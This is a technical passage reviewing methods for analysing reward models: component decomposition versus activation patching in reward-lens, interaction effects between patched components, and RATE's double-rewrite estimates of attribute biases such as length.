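In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) presents a software library built on the exact split of a scalar score and uses it to test whether a component's contribution predicts the effect of changing that component. The two test models were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, each with 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs. Because ArmoRM weights its 19 ratings differently for each prompt, it has no single vector w. The library uses the plain average of the 19 weight vectors instead, so its results for ArmoRM are approximate.

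The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors to the score gap in at least 192 of 200 RewardBench pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. Nadaf then patched all 64 components, replacing each one's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected response. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical and 0 if they were unrelated.

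| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Large contributions thus did not correspond to large patching effects. However, each figure comes from one preference pair, so the averages cover only three pairs per model and are weak evidence of the typical correlation.

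The contributions and the patching results are still likely to disagree. Suppose an early component detects a factual error and a late one turns this into a deduction of 2 points. The early component contributes nothing along w, but patching either component removes the deduction. The contributions also cover only what each component writes at the last token, while patching replaces its output throughout the text. Later components can also compensate for a change, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost effect.

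Part of the disagreement probably comes from the patching itself. On the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last MLP had the largest contribution, at 5.6 points, while patching the first MLP had the largest effect, at 30.3 points. The average score gap on such pairs was only 6.4 points. Replacing the whole preferred response with the rejected one would change the score by exactly the gap between them, so a patch that changes it by 30 points has probably disrupted the model. The library copies activations position by position even though the two responses contain different words, which mixes words from both responses in the first layers. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task.

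Nadaf also added vectors for concepts such as agreement and formality to the hidden state. Skywork's score rose linearly with the amount added, by 0.71 to 1.00 points per unit. These slopes are all 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine between the concept vector and w. Adding a vector right before a scalar head would produce this pattern by algebra alone, so we may learn little from the experiment beyond the cosines. With a categorical head and mean decoding, the line would flatten near both ends of the scale.

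ArmoRM's slopes were only about 1% as large as Skywork's, mostly because the two models use different score scales. For the helpfulness concept, the slope was 0.847 for Skywork and 0.0079 for ArmoRM. Dividing each slope by that model's average score gap on helpfulness pairs gives 0.13 for Skywork and 0.10 for ArmoRM.

### When two components change together

A measured effect is more useful if it still holds after something else in the network changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't establish whether it does. Suppose the readout depends on two linearly connected components through an unknown cubic polynomial, which has 10 coefficients. Single patches leave 3 dimensions of possible polynomials undetermined. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients, and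 single patches leave 40 dimensions undetermined.

The remedy is to measure the interaction. If Y is the readout, and A and B are two components,

interaction = Y(A and B changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed).

In the second term, the researcher must hold B at its original output, because B would otherwise react to the change in A. Kadu and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task and reading out the logit difference. In the median run, the interaction was 2.6% of the second head's typical effect, though the largest value in a run was typically 17%. A preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small interaction, but a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

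Near-additivity in log-odds does not carry over to a mean rating. Suppose probability is split evenly between ratings of 1 and 5, and two components each raise the log-odds of a 5 by two units, with no interaction in log-odds. The mean rises from 3 to 4.52 with either component and to 4.93 with both, so the interaction in the mean is −1.12, almost three quarters of either component's own effect. This interaction arises because the mean cannot exceed 5, but a researcher might conclude from it that the components are redundant.

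### Editing the response

Editing the text avoids the problem of unnatural activations, but it is hard to change one property of a response and nothing else. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses in a data set doesn't isolate length, because the long ones may also be more careful. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o rewrite each response to change a single attribute. But GPT-4o also corrects typos and tidies the formatting without being asked, so the difference in score between the original and the rewrite includes the effect of these changes.

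The solution is to rewrite each text twice, so that both texts in the comparison are GPT-4o rewrites. If the original has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, and the estimate is the second rewrite's score minus the first's. If the original lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

The method relies on two assumptions. The incidental changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the attribute:

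score = f(attribute, fixed features) + g(incidental features).

The difference between the two rewrites' scores is then the effect of the attribute plus a difference between two values of g that averages to zero. Under these assumptions and for bounded scores, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the true effect on average and converges to it as the number of responses grows.

They tested this on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the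 data set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the other two estimates became more biased.

A second test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, on data in which long reviews were made increasingly positive. The simple comparison of averages then showed a growing effect of length, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed constant.

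On widely used reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Much of the apparent preference for long responses may therefore come from the evaluation data. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct an earlier model's biases, including one towards length. By the double-rewrite estimate, the new model reduced the length bias less than the simple comparison suggests, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

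Some attributes don't suit the method. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced "annoyingly the same size". The assumption that incidental changes are equal can also fail, for instance if GPT-4o adds new facts when lengthening a response but does not remove equally valuable ones when shortening it.

The reward models in these experiments all output scalar scores, for which additivity is at least plausible. But additivity fails for mean ratings near the ends of the scale, even if the effects add in log-odds. Suppose again that the only possible ratings are 1 and 5, that the attribute raises the log-odds of a 5 by 1, and that GPT-4o's corrections raise them by 4. If the original response is equally likely to get either rating, adding the attribute raises its mean rating by 0.92. The double rewrite compares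 two corrected texts, with log-odds of 4 and 5, and estimates an increase of 0.045. In log-odds, the effect is 1 for both the original and the corrected text, so applying the double rewrite to the log-odds would give the right answer.
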